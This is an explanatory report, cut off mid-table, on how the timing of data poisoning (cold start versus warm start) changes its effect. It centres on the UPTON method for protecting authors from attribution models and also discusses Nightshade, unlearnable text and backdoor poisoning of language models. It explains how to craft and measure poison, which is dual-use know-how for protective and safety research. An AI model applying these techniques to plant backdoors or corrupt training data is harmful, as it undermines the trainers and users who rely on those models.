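# Cold-start and warm-start data poisoning

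## What cold start and warm start mean in data poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. Some people do it to sabotage a model or plant hidden behaviour in it. Others do it to protect their own photographs or writing, which they alter before posting so that the material is of little use to anyone who trains on it without permission. In a cold start, the poison reaches the model before it has learned its task from clean data, and in a warm start, it reaches the model afterwards. The timing matters because the same poison can work in one case and fail in the other.

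An activist publishes opinion pieces under her own name and would also like to write anonymously. Someone scrapes her signed pieces, along with those of many other writers, and builds an authorship-attribution model, which predicts who most likely wrote a text. They can then run the model on the anonymous pieces. Her publishing platform might try to prevent this by changing a few words in each signed piece before release, so that the model learns her style incorrectly. If the platform has done this since her first post, the scraper has never seen an unaltered piece by her. If it began last month, after ten years of unaltered posts, the scraper may already have a model that recognises her writing, and the altered posts have to undo what that model has learned.

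This form of the distinction comes from *UPTON* (2022), by Wang, Le and Lee. The paper presents a method, also called UPTON, for platforms that want to protect their writers this way.

### How poison gets into a model

A modern attribution model is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Its training data are examples with the right answers attached, here texts with their authors' names. A further number, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answers are. For a single text it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the true author. At p = 0.2 the loss is about 1.61, and at p = 0.9 it is about 0.11. Training lowers the average loss by repeating one small adjustment, the gradient step, many thousands of times:

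w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w denotes the weights and L(w) the loss on a handful of examples. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so the step goes in the opposite direction, and the small number η sets its length. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with the weights of a model pretrained on broad data. Fine-tuning then takes more gradient steps on a smaller set of examples for a specific task.

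This procedure does not check whether the examples are genuine. The US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. The adversary does not need to change the weights directly, because the training procedure updates them using the gradient from a poisoned example, as it does for any other example. The activist's platform must also leave her true name on each piece, and it cannot inspect the scraper's model, so it has to test its edits on its own surrogate model.

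The literature has no settled names for the two parties. Wang and colleagues call the scraper the "attacker" and the platform the "defender", because the scraper threatens the writer's privacy. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) uses the words the other way round. It studies tools that people use to alter their photographs before posting them, and it calls the person who alters the photographs the attacker and the company that scrapes them the defender. This is the usual convention in the poisoning literature, though the paper remarks that it is odd, since the company is the one invading people's privacy. In research on backdoors, such as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the attacker is again whoever alters the data, but there the attacker is malicious.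 So a successful "attack" on face recognition and a successful "defence" in *UPTON* are the same kind of event. From here on, this report calls whoever alters the data the poisoner and whoever trains a model on it the trainer, whatever their motives.

### The scenarios in *UPTON*

Wang and colleagues define their scenarios by a user's posting history. In the cold start, which they consider rare, a user has just joined a platform and posts a first piece, so the platform can poison everything. In the warm start, the user has posted before, and a trainer may already have built an accurate model from those posts. In the third scenario, incremental release, users post daily or weekly, the platform poisons each new batch, and the trainer keeps collecting and retraining. Wang and colleagues regard this as a combination of the other two, harder to defend against and closer to real life.

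*UPTON* defines each scenario for a single user, but its experiments apply it to a whole dataset. For the cold start, *UPTON* poisons every author's training texts and assumes that no other texts by these authors are public. For the warm start, it sets aside part of each dataset as clean text already in circulation (1,000 film reviews by ten reviewers, in one case), lets the trainer's model learn from it, and only then releases poisoned text. A real platform would have established and new users at once, so the same model could be warm for some authors and cold for others. In the tests, two older ways of choosing the edits did some damage in the cold start and almost none in the warm start, while *UPTON*'s own method worked in both.

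A cold start in this sense still begins with a pretrained model. The trainer's models in *UPTON* are RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which had already learned from large amounts of general text before they were trained on film reviews. They had not yet learned to link these particular authors to their styles. The experiments do not cover a network with random weights, which would have to learn English as well as those links.

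### Four things that "warm" can mean

The activist's scraper could have a head start over the poison in several ways. Studies describe models as pretrained, existing or continuously updated, but these terms do not always refer to the same kind of head start.

The scraper might have downloaded a pretrained language model. This is general pretraining, the sense that matters in most work on protected images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with networks that start from random weights. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly tested training from scratch, although people who train on other people's pictures typically start from pretrained weights. By the definitions above, a pretrained model that has yet to learn the task is still cold. But the distinction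 can be unclear. An image generator whose general pretraining included many captioned pictures of dogs has already learned what a poisoner of the word "dog" wants to change.

The scraper might instead have already trained a model on the activist's clean posts. *UPTON* uses "warm start" to mean this earlier clean training on the same task, as does the rest of this report. The term has a similar meaning in machine learning generally, where it does not involve poison. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) describes a company that retrains its model every day on a growing dataset, starting each time from the previous day's weights. The paper found that this tends to lower accuracy even when all the data are clean. In one test, an image classifier trained first on half of the data and then on all of it reached 51.7% accuracy on unseen pictures, compared with 56.2% for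 one trained on all of it from a random start. Poison is therefore not necessarily the cause of a fall in accuracy after a warm start, and a careful experiment needs an unpoisoned warm-started model for comparison.

A third possibility is that the scraper still has the old posts and trains on old and new together. The clean posts then keep producing gradients. If the trainer continues on poisoned text alone, the clean posts affect the model only through what it has already learned from them, and every further gradient step can weaken that effect. Wang and colleagues define the poison rate as the share of all texts that are poisoned, so 3,000 poisoned reviews and 1,000 clean ones make a rate of 75%. This suggests a mixture, but they never state plainly whether the clean texts take part in the second round of training, and the same 75% could describe either procedure. The presence of clean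 data can be decisive in face recognition, where Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered picture online can greatly reduce a user's protection.

Finally, the scraper might have saved a copy of the model from before the altered posts appeared, and could go back to it if the new one does badly. Later poison then does the trainer no harm, however potent it is, at least as long as the activist's style does not change much. The same is true if the trainer uses only old data. *UPTON*'s warm-start trainer does neither and goes on to train on the poisoned text.

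### What the poisoner wants, and how to measure it

The activist's platform is meant to make the model fail on ordinary, unaltered text. NIST calls this availability poisoning, and *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) calls it indiscriminate. Unlearnable examples have the same purpose. They are images altered so that a model trained on them does badly on clean images. The natural measure is accuracy on clean test data, and lower accuracy means the poison works better. The floor is chance, which is about 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred.

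Even here the conventions vary. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues report the error rate on a protected user's unaltered pictures, which rises when the poison works. Lu and colleagues report the drop in accuracy. Their best result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, lowered one network's accuracy from about 95% to 89%, which they count as very effective. Li and colleagues, with the same dataset and type of network, look for a fall to around 10%. The standards differ so much because Lu and colleagues let the poisoner add poisoned images amounting to 3% of the clean training set, while Li and colleagues let the poisoner alter every training image. The papers also calculate the percentage of poison differently. Lu and colleagues divide by the clean data alone, so their 100% would be a poison rate of 50% in *UPTON*.

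A poisoner may instead want to change one concept and leave most of the model alone. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) poisons text-to-image generators so that, for example, a request for a dog produces a cat. To measure the effect, Shan and colleagues generate 1,000 images of the concept with the poisoned model and use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to sort them into a fixed list of objects or styles. The success rate is the share of images that CLIP classifies as something other than the requested concept. This rate can reach 8% even for clean generators. Shan and colleagues also had 185 people rate how well images matched their prompts, and the success rate was generally higher when measured by these ratings than by CLIP.

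The third goal is a backdoor, behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Unlike in the example of the activist's platform, the poisoner wants the model to work normally the rest of the time so that nobody notices. Accuracy on clean inputs cannot show whether the backdoor works, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) recommends also measuring the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues report it alongside clean accuracy, the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally, and near-trigger accuracy, the same share for inputs with a similar but different trigger. A good backdoor scores high on all three measures.

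For one of their backdoors, which makes a language model produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues instead use perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to picking each token (a word or piece of a word) from 50 equally likely ones. They count the attack as a success if perplexity rises by more than 50 after the trigger. Backdoors are also the only kind of poisoning in NIST's taxonomy that requires the poisoner to control test inputs as well as training data. The activist's platform could not use one because it never sees the anonymous pieces.

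A figure from one of these fields is therefore a poor guide to a figure from another. An accuracy of 35% on clean inputs is a success for *UPTON* but would be a failure for a backdoor, because the trainer would notice at once. An 80% success rate in *Nightshade* is measured on everyday prompts without a trigger, against a baseline of up to 8%, whereas a backdoor's success rate is measured only on triggered inputs. Comparisons between cold and warm starts make sense within a single study, where the goal and the measure stay fixed while the state of the model changes.

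### The same words in optimisation

In a separate sense, "cold-start" and "warm-start" also name two ways of computing poison. A poisoner who wants to do as much damage as possible faces a problem with two levels. At the outer level, the poisoner chooses the poison that maximises the model's loss on clean data. At the inner level, the poisoner works out which weights a trainer would end up with, given that poison. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, distinguish two methods for such two-level problems. The cold-start method resets the inner model to its initial weights after every change at the outer level and trains it again, which takes a lot of compute. The warm-start method continues training from the current weights.

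Lu and colleagues borrow these terms for the model that the poisoner simulates on their own computer. Poison from what they call a partial warm start did more harm than poison from a cold start. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it lowered one network's accuracy by 1.11 points, compared with 0.80 for the cold start. They test the poison on a model trained from scratch on clean and poisoned data together, so neither label describes that model. Their cold-start simulation repeatedly returns to weights already trained for the task on clean data.

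## UPTON: poisoning text to defeat authorship attribution

Before UPTON, a writer who wanted to stay anonymous could try authorship obfuscation, which means editing the anonymous text until a model attributes it to someone else. Wang and colleagues see three problems with this. The writer usually needs access to the model, and a scraper who wants to unmask people has no reason to grant it. The edits also come late, when the writer's signed texts are already public and the scraper may have finished training on them. Finally, each writer has to work alone, one text at a time.

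UPTON shifts the job of editing to the publishing platform, which alters the signed texts instead. The edits must be slight enough for writers and readers to accept. Wang and colleagues published the method in December 2023 in the *Findings* of EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

### From a signed text to a poisoned one

The platform first trains its surrogate model to identify the authors of clean signed texts. Wang and colleagues use BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018 built on a type of neural network called a transformer. They expect a scraper to use a different transformer, because transformers do best at attribution. The method relies on different transformers identifying an author by the same writing habits.

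The platform then looks for the edits that most mislead the surrogate. They solve

max over δ of Σᵢ L(F(tᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ)

Here tᵢ is a signed text, δᵢ the edits to it, yᵢ its true author, F the surrogate and L the loss. In words, the edited texts should leave the surrogate as wrong as possible about who wrote them. This takes probability away from the true author but leaves open which other author receives it. Wang and colleagues therefore also write the problem with a wrong author yᵢ* as the target:

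min over δ of Σᵢ L(F(tᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ*)

Suppose the surrogate gives a 90% chance that the activist wrote one of her pieces and a 6% chance that a sports columnist did. After two substitutions, the chances are 45% and 50%. The loss, −ln p, has risen from 0.11 to 0.80 for the activist and fallen from 2.81 to 0.69 for the columnist. The surrogate now attributes the piece to the columnist, so the search can stop.

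The search follows TextFooler, an earlier method for fooling text classifiers. It ranks the words in a piece by how much each one affects the surrogate's prediction, then tries synonyms for the most important word. A synonym must be the same part of speech as the original, and a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, checks that the meaning has stayed roughly the same. The search skips very common words such as "the". If the surrogate still does not predict the intended author, the search moves to the next word in the ranking.

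The platform then publishes the edited piece under the activist's name. The label is correct, but the surrogate now attributes the text to the columnist. If the scraper's model reacts in the same way, it learns to connect the activist's name with the columnist's habits. Her anonymous piece has not been edited, so it still has her own habits.

### Choosing the wrong author

How well this works depends on the choice of yᵢ*. Wang and colleagues compare three strategies and show how each would alter the same film review of about 60 words.

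Non-target poisoning edits a text only until the surrogate attributes it to someone other than its true author. Any wrong author will do, so the search stops at the nearest boundary and very little editing is needed. In the printed review, only one quotation mark changes. But a text that has barely crossed a boundary keeps nearly all of its author's habits, so the scraper's model learns much of what it would from a clean text.

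Sample-wide poisoning picks a random wrong author for each text. It shifts one of the activist's pieces towards the columnist, the next towards a film critic and the next towards a food writer. Since the chosen author may write nothing like her, the search has to change more words. It replaces eight words in the printed review, changing "straight" to "true", for example, and "knows best" to "knows considerably".

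UPTON's own strategy, class-wide poisoning, gives all of an author's texts the same wrong author. To find one, the platform picks 100 of her clean texts at random, edits each by the non-target method and records whom the surrogate names afterwards. The most frequent name becomes the target:

u* = majority of F(t̃₁), …, F(t̃₁₀₀)

where t̃₁ to t̃₁₀₀ are the edited trial texts of author u. If 58 of the activist's trial texts end up with the columnist, 30 with the film critic and the rest elsewhere, the platform discards the trial edits and pushes everything she has written towards the columnist. The majority rule picks out the author whose region is easiest to reach from hers, which keeps the edits small. In the printed review, a woman who was "very charming" becomes "really charming", and no other word changes.

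Wang and colleagues call the intended result a "circle of defense". For example, a platform with three writers might shift an activist's texts towards a columnist's style, the columnist's towards a critic's, and the critic's towards the activist's. The scraped training data then has the activist's name on texts that resemble the columnist's, and the critic's name on texts that resemble the activist's. A model trained on this data attributes the activist's anonymous piece to the critic. Only a platform that controls many people's texts can arrange this, because the activist's protection comes mostly from edits to the critic's texts.

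However, the majority rule doesn't guarantee that the circle closes. The activist and the critic might both have the columnist as their nearest neighbour, while the columnist has the critic. Then nobody's texts move into the activist's region. Her own edited texts lie just outside it, still labelled with her name, so a model might well still recognise her. This could be one reason why UPTON never brings accuracy down to chance.

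### Accuracy after cold and warm starts

Wang and colleagues test the strategies on four collections of text. WJO contains opinion pieces by ten authors, which they gathered from the *Western Journal*. IMDb10 and IMDb62 contain film reviews by 10 and 62 reviewers, and Enron contains emails by 100 people at the energy company Enron. The trainer uses RoBERTa and DistilBERT, two variants of BERT, and the test texts are always unedited.

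The scenarios use different amounts of text. The table also shows the number of poisoned texts at a 75% poison rate, assuming the clean part keeps its stated size.

| | WJO | IMDb10 | IMDb62 | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 10 | 10 | 62 | 100 |
| Accuracy by chance, if authors are equally common | 10% | 10% | 1.6% | 1% |
| Cold start: poisoned texts | 600 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Warm start: clean texts learned first | 310 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
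| Warm start: poisoned texts at a 75% rate | 930 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

RoBERTa's accuracy on the test texts came out as follows.

| Training | WJO | IMDb10 | IMDb62 | Enron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 76.87% | 98.65% | 95.23% | 89.93% |
| Cold start, non-target | 70.14% | 74.53% | 77.48% | 66.36% |
| Cold start, sample-wide | 59.41% | 68.45% | 71.41% | 65.10% |
| Cold start, class-wide | 29.39% | 39.02% | 31.27% | 34.55% |
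| Warm start, 75% poison, non-target | 76.95% | 98.58% | 96.03% | 90.20% |
| Warm start, 75% poison, sample-wide | 77.01% | 97.72% | 95.86% | 88.69% |
| Warm start, 75% poison, class-wide | 32.86% | 36.18% | 39.45% | 32.16% |
| Warm start, 50% poison, non-target | 74.75% | 97.99% | 96.18% | 91.51% |
| Warm start, 50% poison, sample-wide | 76.22% | 98.63% | 95.24% | 88.79% |
| Warm start, 50% poison, class-wide | 35.75% | 41.64% | 43.00% | 38.11% |
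| Warm start, 25% poison, non-target | 75.71% | 99.05% | 95.91% | 90.13% |
| Warm start, 25% poison, sample-wide | 77.53% | 98.25% | 94.41% | 90.10% |
| Warm start, 25% poison, class-wide | 41.58% | 58.01% | 49.39% | 54.80% |

In the cold start, every strategy lowered accuracy. On IMDb10, RoBERTa lost 24 points to non-target poisoning, 30 to sample-wide poisoning and almost 60 to class-wide poisoning. In the warm start, non-target and sample-wide poisoning had almost no effect. Even with three poisoned reviews for every clean one, accuracy on IMDb10 stayed within a point of the clean figure. On IMDb62 it rose slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the edited texts making the model more robust, but the rise was less than a point and may be noise. They argue that the two strategies fail because texts scattered towards random authors cannot overwrite the compact clusters a trained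 model has already formed, whereas texts that all move the same way can.

Class-wide poisoning remained effective, and higher poison rates reduced accuracy more, except for DistilBERT on Enron, where accuracy rose from 42.44% at a 25% poison rate to 45.37% at 50%.

Class-wide poisoning was not always weaker in the warm start, which is supposed to be the harder case for the poisoner. At a 75% poisoning rate, RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDb10 and Enron was about two and a half points lower after the warm start than after the cold start. On WJO and IMDb62, it was about three and eight points higher, respectively. Averaged over both models and all four collections, accuracy was 34.6% after the cold start and 36.6% after the warm start. The amount of poison does not explain the pattern, since IMDb10 had fewer poisoned texts in the warm start and WJO had more.

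To test incremental release, Wang and colleagues kept retraining the warm-start RoBERTa models on new batches of poisoned text. On IMDb62, the class-wide strategy cut accuracy to 36.34% after 10,000 poisoned reviews, while accuracy stayed around 95% under the other two strategies. The one-off warm start had left accuracy at 39.45% after 15,000 poisoned reviews. Publishing the poisoned text in batches therefore did not weaken its effect, at least when every new text was poisoned.

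The edited texts stayed close to the originals by BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning that gives identical texts 100%. In the cold start, class-wide texts scored 95% to 97% and sample-wide texts scored 90% to 93%. Wang and colleagues also tried asking GPT-3.5 to remove an author's style, but it tended to rewrite the whole text and change its meaning. They concede that UPTON may still make a distinctive writer's style less recognizable, and that a platform would have to delay each post while it computes the edits.

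### How much the results establish

The gap between class-wide poisoning and the other strategies is large. In the warm start, it is at least 21 points for both models, on every collection and at every poison rate. It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the earlier clean training, because the experiment lacks some measurements that would isolate that effect.

The warm-start table doesn't appear to give the accuracy of the warm-started model just before the poison arrived. It lists a clean accuracy of 98.65% on IMDb10, and its clean figures for all the collections match those in the cold-start table. But the cold-start comparison uses 5,000 reviews from IMDb10, and the warm-started model had learned from only 1,000, so its accuracy may have been much lower. For the incremental run, Wang and colleagues say they chose batches that could train a clean model to around 50% accuracy,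 and for IMDb10 that batch was also 1,000 reviews.

If the warm-started model really began at about 50%, class-wide poisoning lowered its accuracy by only about 14 points, a much smaller drop than if it had started at 98.65%. The other strategies would have raised its accuracy to about 98%, so the poisoned reviews would have been nearly as good for training as clean ones. Yet Wang and colleagues also state that the incremental run began from the clean accuracies in the table. The two statements can hardly both be true of the same training procedure. The Enron batch size is also puzzling, because the collection has 100 authors and a model trained on only 60 emails would have seen nothing by at least 40 of those authors.

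It is also unclear whether the clean texts stay in the training data. If they do, the warm start differs from the cold start in two ways, since the model has learned from clean texts beforehand and also keeps learning from them. Either difference could explain why the weaker strategies fail. Training a cold-started RoBERTa on the same mixture of clean and poisoned reviews in a single run would have helped separate them. If non-target poisoning failed there too, the presence of clean reviews would be enough to explain the failure. A second control, a warm-started model given further clean reviews instead of the poisoned ones, would have measured any harm from warm-starting itself. The main tables include neither control.

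The tables give one figure per setting and no spread, so they don't show how much the results vary by chance. A test with NeuSpell, a spelling corrector, gives a rough idea. Wang and colleagues ran it over the training texts to see whether a scraper could remove the poison this way. It made about nine corrections per hundred texts on WJO, whether or not the texts were poisoned, as expected, since UPTON's substitutes are correctly spelled words. They describe the resulting accuracies as similar to those without correction. But class-wide accuracy after correction was 40.60% on WJO and 24.70% on IMDb10, compared with 29.39% and 39.02% for RoBERTa's cold start. The differences from DistilBERT's cold-start figures are about 5 and 10 points. If the corrector changed almost nothing, much of this difference is probably variation between training runs. The cold and warm results for class-wide poisoning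 differ by at most eight points, so they cannot show which start is harder.

Some of the printed numbers are also unreliable. Wang and colleagues give the sample-wide drop for RoBERTa on WJO as 10.46 points, but 76.87 minus 59.41 is 17.46. The figure 10.46 is correct for DistilBERT under non-target poisoning, so it may be a copying error. Another test, on IMDb10 with 50% poison, pairs each of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT as the surrogate with each of the other two as the trainer's model. All six pairings ended between 33% and 45%, which is good evidence that the poison transfers between these models. But for a BERT surrogate with RoBERTa, the warm-start table gives 41.64%, while this test gives 32.99% if the axes are labeled correctly.

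The remaining accuracy matters more to the activist than any of this. With 100 authors, chance is 1%, so a scraper who picks the right one about 35% of the time has learned a lot, although Wang and colleagues call that an "impractical level". Even on IMDb10, 39% is about four times chance. Accuracy may also vary widely between authors. Wang and colleagues say they do not distinguish between authors when measuring performance, so 35% could mean that every author is safe two times out of three, or that a third of the authors have almost no protection. The second could happen if the circle does not close.

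A scraper who suspects class-wide poisoning might be able to reverse it, because the strategy consistently replaces each author with another. In the warm start, the scraper already has old, unedited texts by known authors. They could run the poisoned model on these, find that it usually attributes the activist's texts to the critic, and infer the activist when it attributes an anonymous text to the critic. This would work poorly where the model attributes several authors' texts to the same person. Sample-wide poisoning is weaker, but it has no such pattern to reverse.

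Wang and colleagues observe that people often publish on several platforms, which gives scrapers more to train on. This complicates the cold start, because someone who has just joined one platform may have years of signed posts on another. A scraper who has trained on those posts already has a warm model when that person joins.

### Where the claim about earlier work comes from

Wang and colleagues treat it as already known that sample-wide poisoning fails in a warm start, and they cite *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021) for the finding. But Emmery and colleagues substitute words in the texts given to an already trained classifier, to hide the writer's gender. They do not poison training data or retrain the classifier, so their study does not test poisoning in a warm start.

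Their task could not have separated the strategies anyway, because the classifiers choose between two classes and each text therefore has only one wrong class. Drawing a wrong class at random for each text, giving all of a class's texts the same wrong class, and accepting any wrong class all lead to the same target. The study does support the narrower claim that word substitutions chosen with one model can mislead another model that the person making them cannot inspect. UPTON also depends on this claim. The evidence that scattered poison fails against a warm-started attribution model comes from UPTON's own experiment.

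### Unlearnable text after UPTON

Later work on unlearnable text has moved from authorship to large language models. It does not repeat UPTON's experiments, but it bears on two questions they raise: whether poison can overcome what a model has already learned, and whether clean text in the training data cancels the poison's effect.

*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (Java, Shahid and Agarwal, 2024) addresses the first of these. Its method, RegText, adds words to a text instead of replacing them. It finds rare words that occur mainly with one label, such as the name of a film director whose films happen to have positive reviews, and inserts them into more texts with that label. A model can use the inserted words as a shortcut, predicting the training labels without learning much about the reviews, but clean test reviews do not have these words.

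RegText ranks each word w for a label y by

score(w, y) = PMI(w, y) − λ log₂(1 + F_w)

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. F_w is the number of times the word occurs in the dataset, and λ determines how heavily the score penalises common words. Java and colleagues set λ to 2, so a word that occurs three times loses 4 points and one that occurs 1,023 times loses 20. "Good" may well occur more often in positive reviews, but it is too common to rank high, and a model that learned from it would be learning something true about reviews. Unlike UPTON, this ranking doesn't need a surrogate model.

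Java and colleagues compare each poisoned model with its zero-shot accuracy, meaning its accuracy before any fine-tuning on the dataset. This baseline is useful when a model starts with some ability. A version of the language model Mistral could already tell positive from negative film reviews with 94.7% accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean reviews raised this to 97%, and fine-tuning on RegText reviews lowered it to 74%. Five of the six models they tested on film reviews ended below their zero-shot accuracy, so the poison both prevented learning and removed some of the ability these models already had.

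The effect was uneven, however. Another version of Mistral began at 15.4% on a mixed set of sentiment tasks, reached 66.1% with clean fine-tuning and still reached 57.9% with RegText. Java and colleagues found that models that had already been trained to follow instructions were usually hurt more. They also compared RegText with an older method, which replaces words to minimize a surrogate model's training loss. The older method had almost no effect, but this comparison is less informative because the method was so slow that they applied it to only about 2% of the film reviews and left the rest clean.

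These models fall somewhere between cold and warm, because broad pretraining had already taught them what a positive review looks like. It had probably not taught RoBERTa to tell ten particular reviewers apart, so results on sentiment can't be used to predict results on authorship directly.

*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite texts so that they damage models trained on them. For each batch of questions and answers, the rewriter proposes four versions of the questions and leaves the answers unchanged, much as UPTON leaves the authors' names unchanged. A fresh surrogate then trains on each version and is tested on clean questions. The rewriter gets a higher reward when the surrogate does worse, and a penalty if the text drifts too far in meaning or becomes unnatural. Over many rounds, reinforcement learning makes the rewarded kinds of rewriting more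 common.

UPTON edits a text until a surrogate trained on clean data misclassifies it, and relies on this to spoil later training. Zhao and colleagues instead run that later training on a small scale and measure the damage directly. Training their rewriter this way takes much more computation, but afterwards it can process a batch in one pass.

On Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, TextCloak lowered average accuracy over six sets of tasks by 17.7 points compared with clean fine-tuning. The older text methods that Zhao and colleagues tried, including RegText, lowered it by less than 3 points. RegText was built for tasks with a fixed set of labels, so its weak results on mathematics and programming are little evidence of how well it works on its intended tasks. Two of the six sets account for most of TextCloak's average drop. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 37.7% on school science questions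 and from 67.3% to 41.2% on medical exam questions, both far below the zero-shot level. Accuracy on the other four sets fell by an average of 6.5 points.

Some of the damage in such tests may come from models no longer answering in the expected format. One untouched model scored 11.2% on reading-comprehension questions with four options, where guessing would give about 25%. In another case, adding five random tokens to each text did more harm than TextCloak. These problems make the results for other models harder to interpret, but they do not affect the zero-shot figures for Qwen3-8B, which are well above chance on the multiple-choice sets.

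The tests with clean data matter most for UPTON. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000, filling the rest with clean examples from the same dataset. Raising the poisoned share from zero to 20% cut accuracy from 91.7% to 49.2% on the science questions and from 63.9% to 31.3% on the medical questions. Clean examples from similar datasets did not help much either. Poisoned text can therefore do severe damage even when most of the training data is clean, and UPTON's results at a 25% poison rate are possible whether or not its clean texts stayed in the training data.

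Zhao and colleagues fine-tune the model on the clean and poisoned examples together from the start, whereas a warm start would train it on the clean examples before adding the poison. Neither they nor Java and colleagues include UPTON in their comparisons or test authorship attribution.

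## Why earlier clean training changes the effect of poison

Whether earlier clean training protects a model depends partly on how the poison relates to what the model has already learned. Redundant poison keeps an author's real style in the text and adds another clue to the same name. Contradictory poison puts the author's name on text in someone else's style. The calculations below use two models built for this report. Both are much simpler than a real network, but they separate causes that UPTON's experiments do not. Research on shortcuts, wrong labels and forgetting gives some idea of how far to trust them.

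### Redundant poison

Suppose there are only two authors, the activist (y = 1) and the columnist (y = −1). Every text has a style feature s, which equals y. The poisoner adds a shortcut p = 3y to every training text, so the shortcut points to the same author as the style and is three times as strong. In clean texts, p is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The model computes

f = w₁s + w₂p

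and names the activist if f is positive. Its score m = yf is high when it strongly favours the right author. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a gradient step on a poisoned text is

(w₁, w₂) ← (w₁, w₂) + η · 1/(1 + eᵐ) · (1, 3)

The factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong author. Training stops when the score reaches 6, at which point this probability is about 0.25%.

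A cold-started model begins with weights (0, 0). Each step adds three times as much to the shortcut's weight as to the style's, so training ends at (0.6, 1.8), and the shortcut supplies 5.4 of the 6 points. On clean texts the shortcut is only noise, and the accuracy is Φ(w₁/w₂), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The accuracy is therefore Φ(1/3), or 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

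In the warm start, clean training has already brought the weights to (5, 0). The score on poisoned texts therefore starts at 5, and the model has only one more point to gain. The first gradient factor is 0.0067, compared with 0.5 in the cold start, because the model already predicts the training label with high confidence. The weights end at (5.1, 0.3), with nearly 100% accuracy on clean texts.

Warm starts also come in degrees. From (1, 0), training ends at (1.5, 1.5), and accuracy is 84%.

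Researchers call the underlying effect gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term and reported an experiment that brightened every dog picture and darkened every cat picture. Brightness then separated the classes perfectly and starved the other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves, for simplified networks with two features, that strengthening the dominant feature can weaken the trained network's response to the other. In one demonstration, shifting the training points slightly made two classes separable by a straight line, and a network with 500 hidden units then ignored one of the two coordinates. Longer training and several standard remedies did not change this. Both papers mainly study superficial features that crowd out useful ones, whereas in a warm start the network learns the useful feature first, and that feature crowds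 out the poison.

The small gradient would not protect the model if training went on forever. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that a linear model with logistic loss ends up weighting its features in the same proportions from any starting point, provided that a linear boundary can separate the classes. For the poisoned texts here, those proportions are 1 to 3, so even the warm-started model would eventually fall to 63% accuracy. But this decline is extremely slow. To bring accuracy down to 90%, the score would have to reach about 23, which takes roughly 25 million times as much training as reaching 6. The protection therefore depends on the trainer stopping at a reasonable point, which trainers do in practice.

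### Pretraining as a stronger style feature

Broad pretraining can help a model that has never seen these authors. It might make style easier to pick out of a text, even though the model has yet to connect any style with a name. In the calculation, this means setting s = ay, with a larger than 1, and still starting from weights of zero. Accuracy on clean texts is then

Φ(a²/3)

which is 63% for a = 1, 91% for a = 2 and 99.9% for a = 3. The strength counts twice because a stronger feature gains weight faster and also adds more to the score for each unit of weight.

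If the shortcut has strength b instead of 3, the accuracy is Φ(a²/b). A poisoner could therefore offset the effect of pretraining with a stronger shortcut, as long as the shortcut stays inconspicuous. At a = 3, the shortcut would need a strength of 27 to bring accuracy back down to 63%. Li and colleagues do something similar with images, optimising each perturbation until it makes a pretrained network predict a wrong class whatever the picture shows.

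In an experiment that fits this account, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, trained image networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which 95% of the cats but 5% of the dogs were dark, then tested them on pictures without this imbalance. A network that started from random weights relied mostly on colour, while one pretrained on ImageNet relied more on the animal. However, ImageNet contains many labelled dogs and cats, so the pretrained network had already learned something very close to the task, and the experiment is nearly a warm start.

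Pretraining helped less when the task was to tell water birds from land birds, with 95% of each kind photographed against its usual background. The pretrained network recognised 93% of water birds in front of water but only 47% of those in front of land. In the formula, pretraining might have raised a, but not enough. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) also found that networks resist shortcuts better if the layers that extract features were trained on clean data, because the final layers then have to work with features that are useful for the real task.

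### Contradictory poison

Now suppose that each poisoned text has the other author's style, s = −y, and no shortcut. The warm-started model has a score of −5 on these texts, so it is confidently wrong about all of them. Its first gradient factor is 0.993, about 148 times as large as with redundant poison, and each step lowers the style weight. By the time the score reaches 6, the weight has fallen from 5 to −6, and the model assigns every clean text to the wrong author. A cold start ends at the same weight, so the earlier clean training makes no difference to the outcome.

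Adding the shortcut to the contradictory texts changes this, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Poisoned texts | Starting weights | Final weights | Accuracy on clean texts |
|---|---|---|---|
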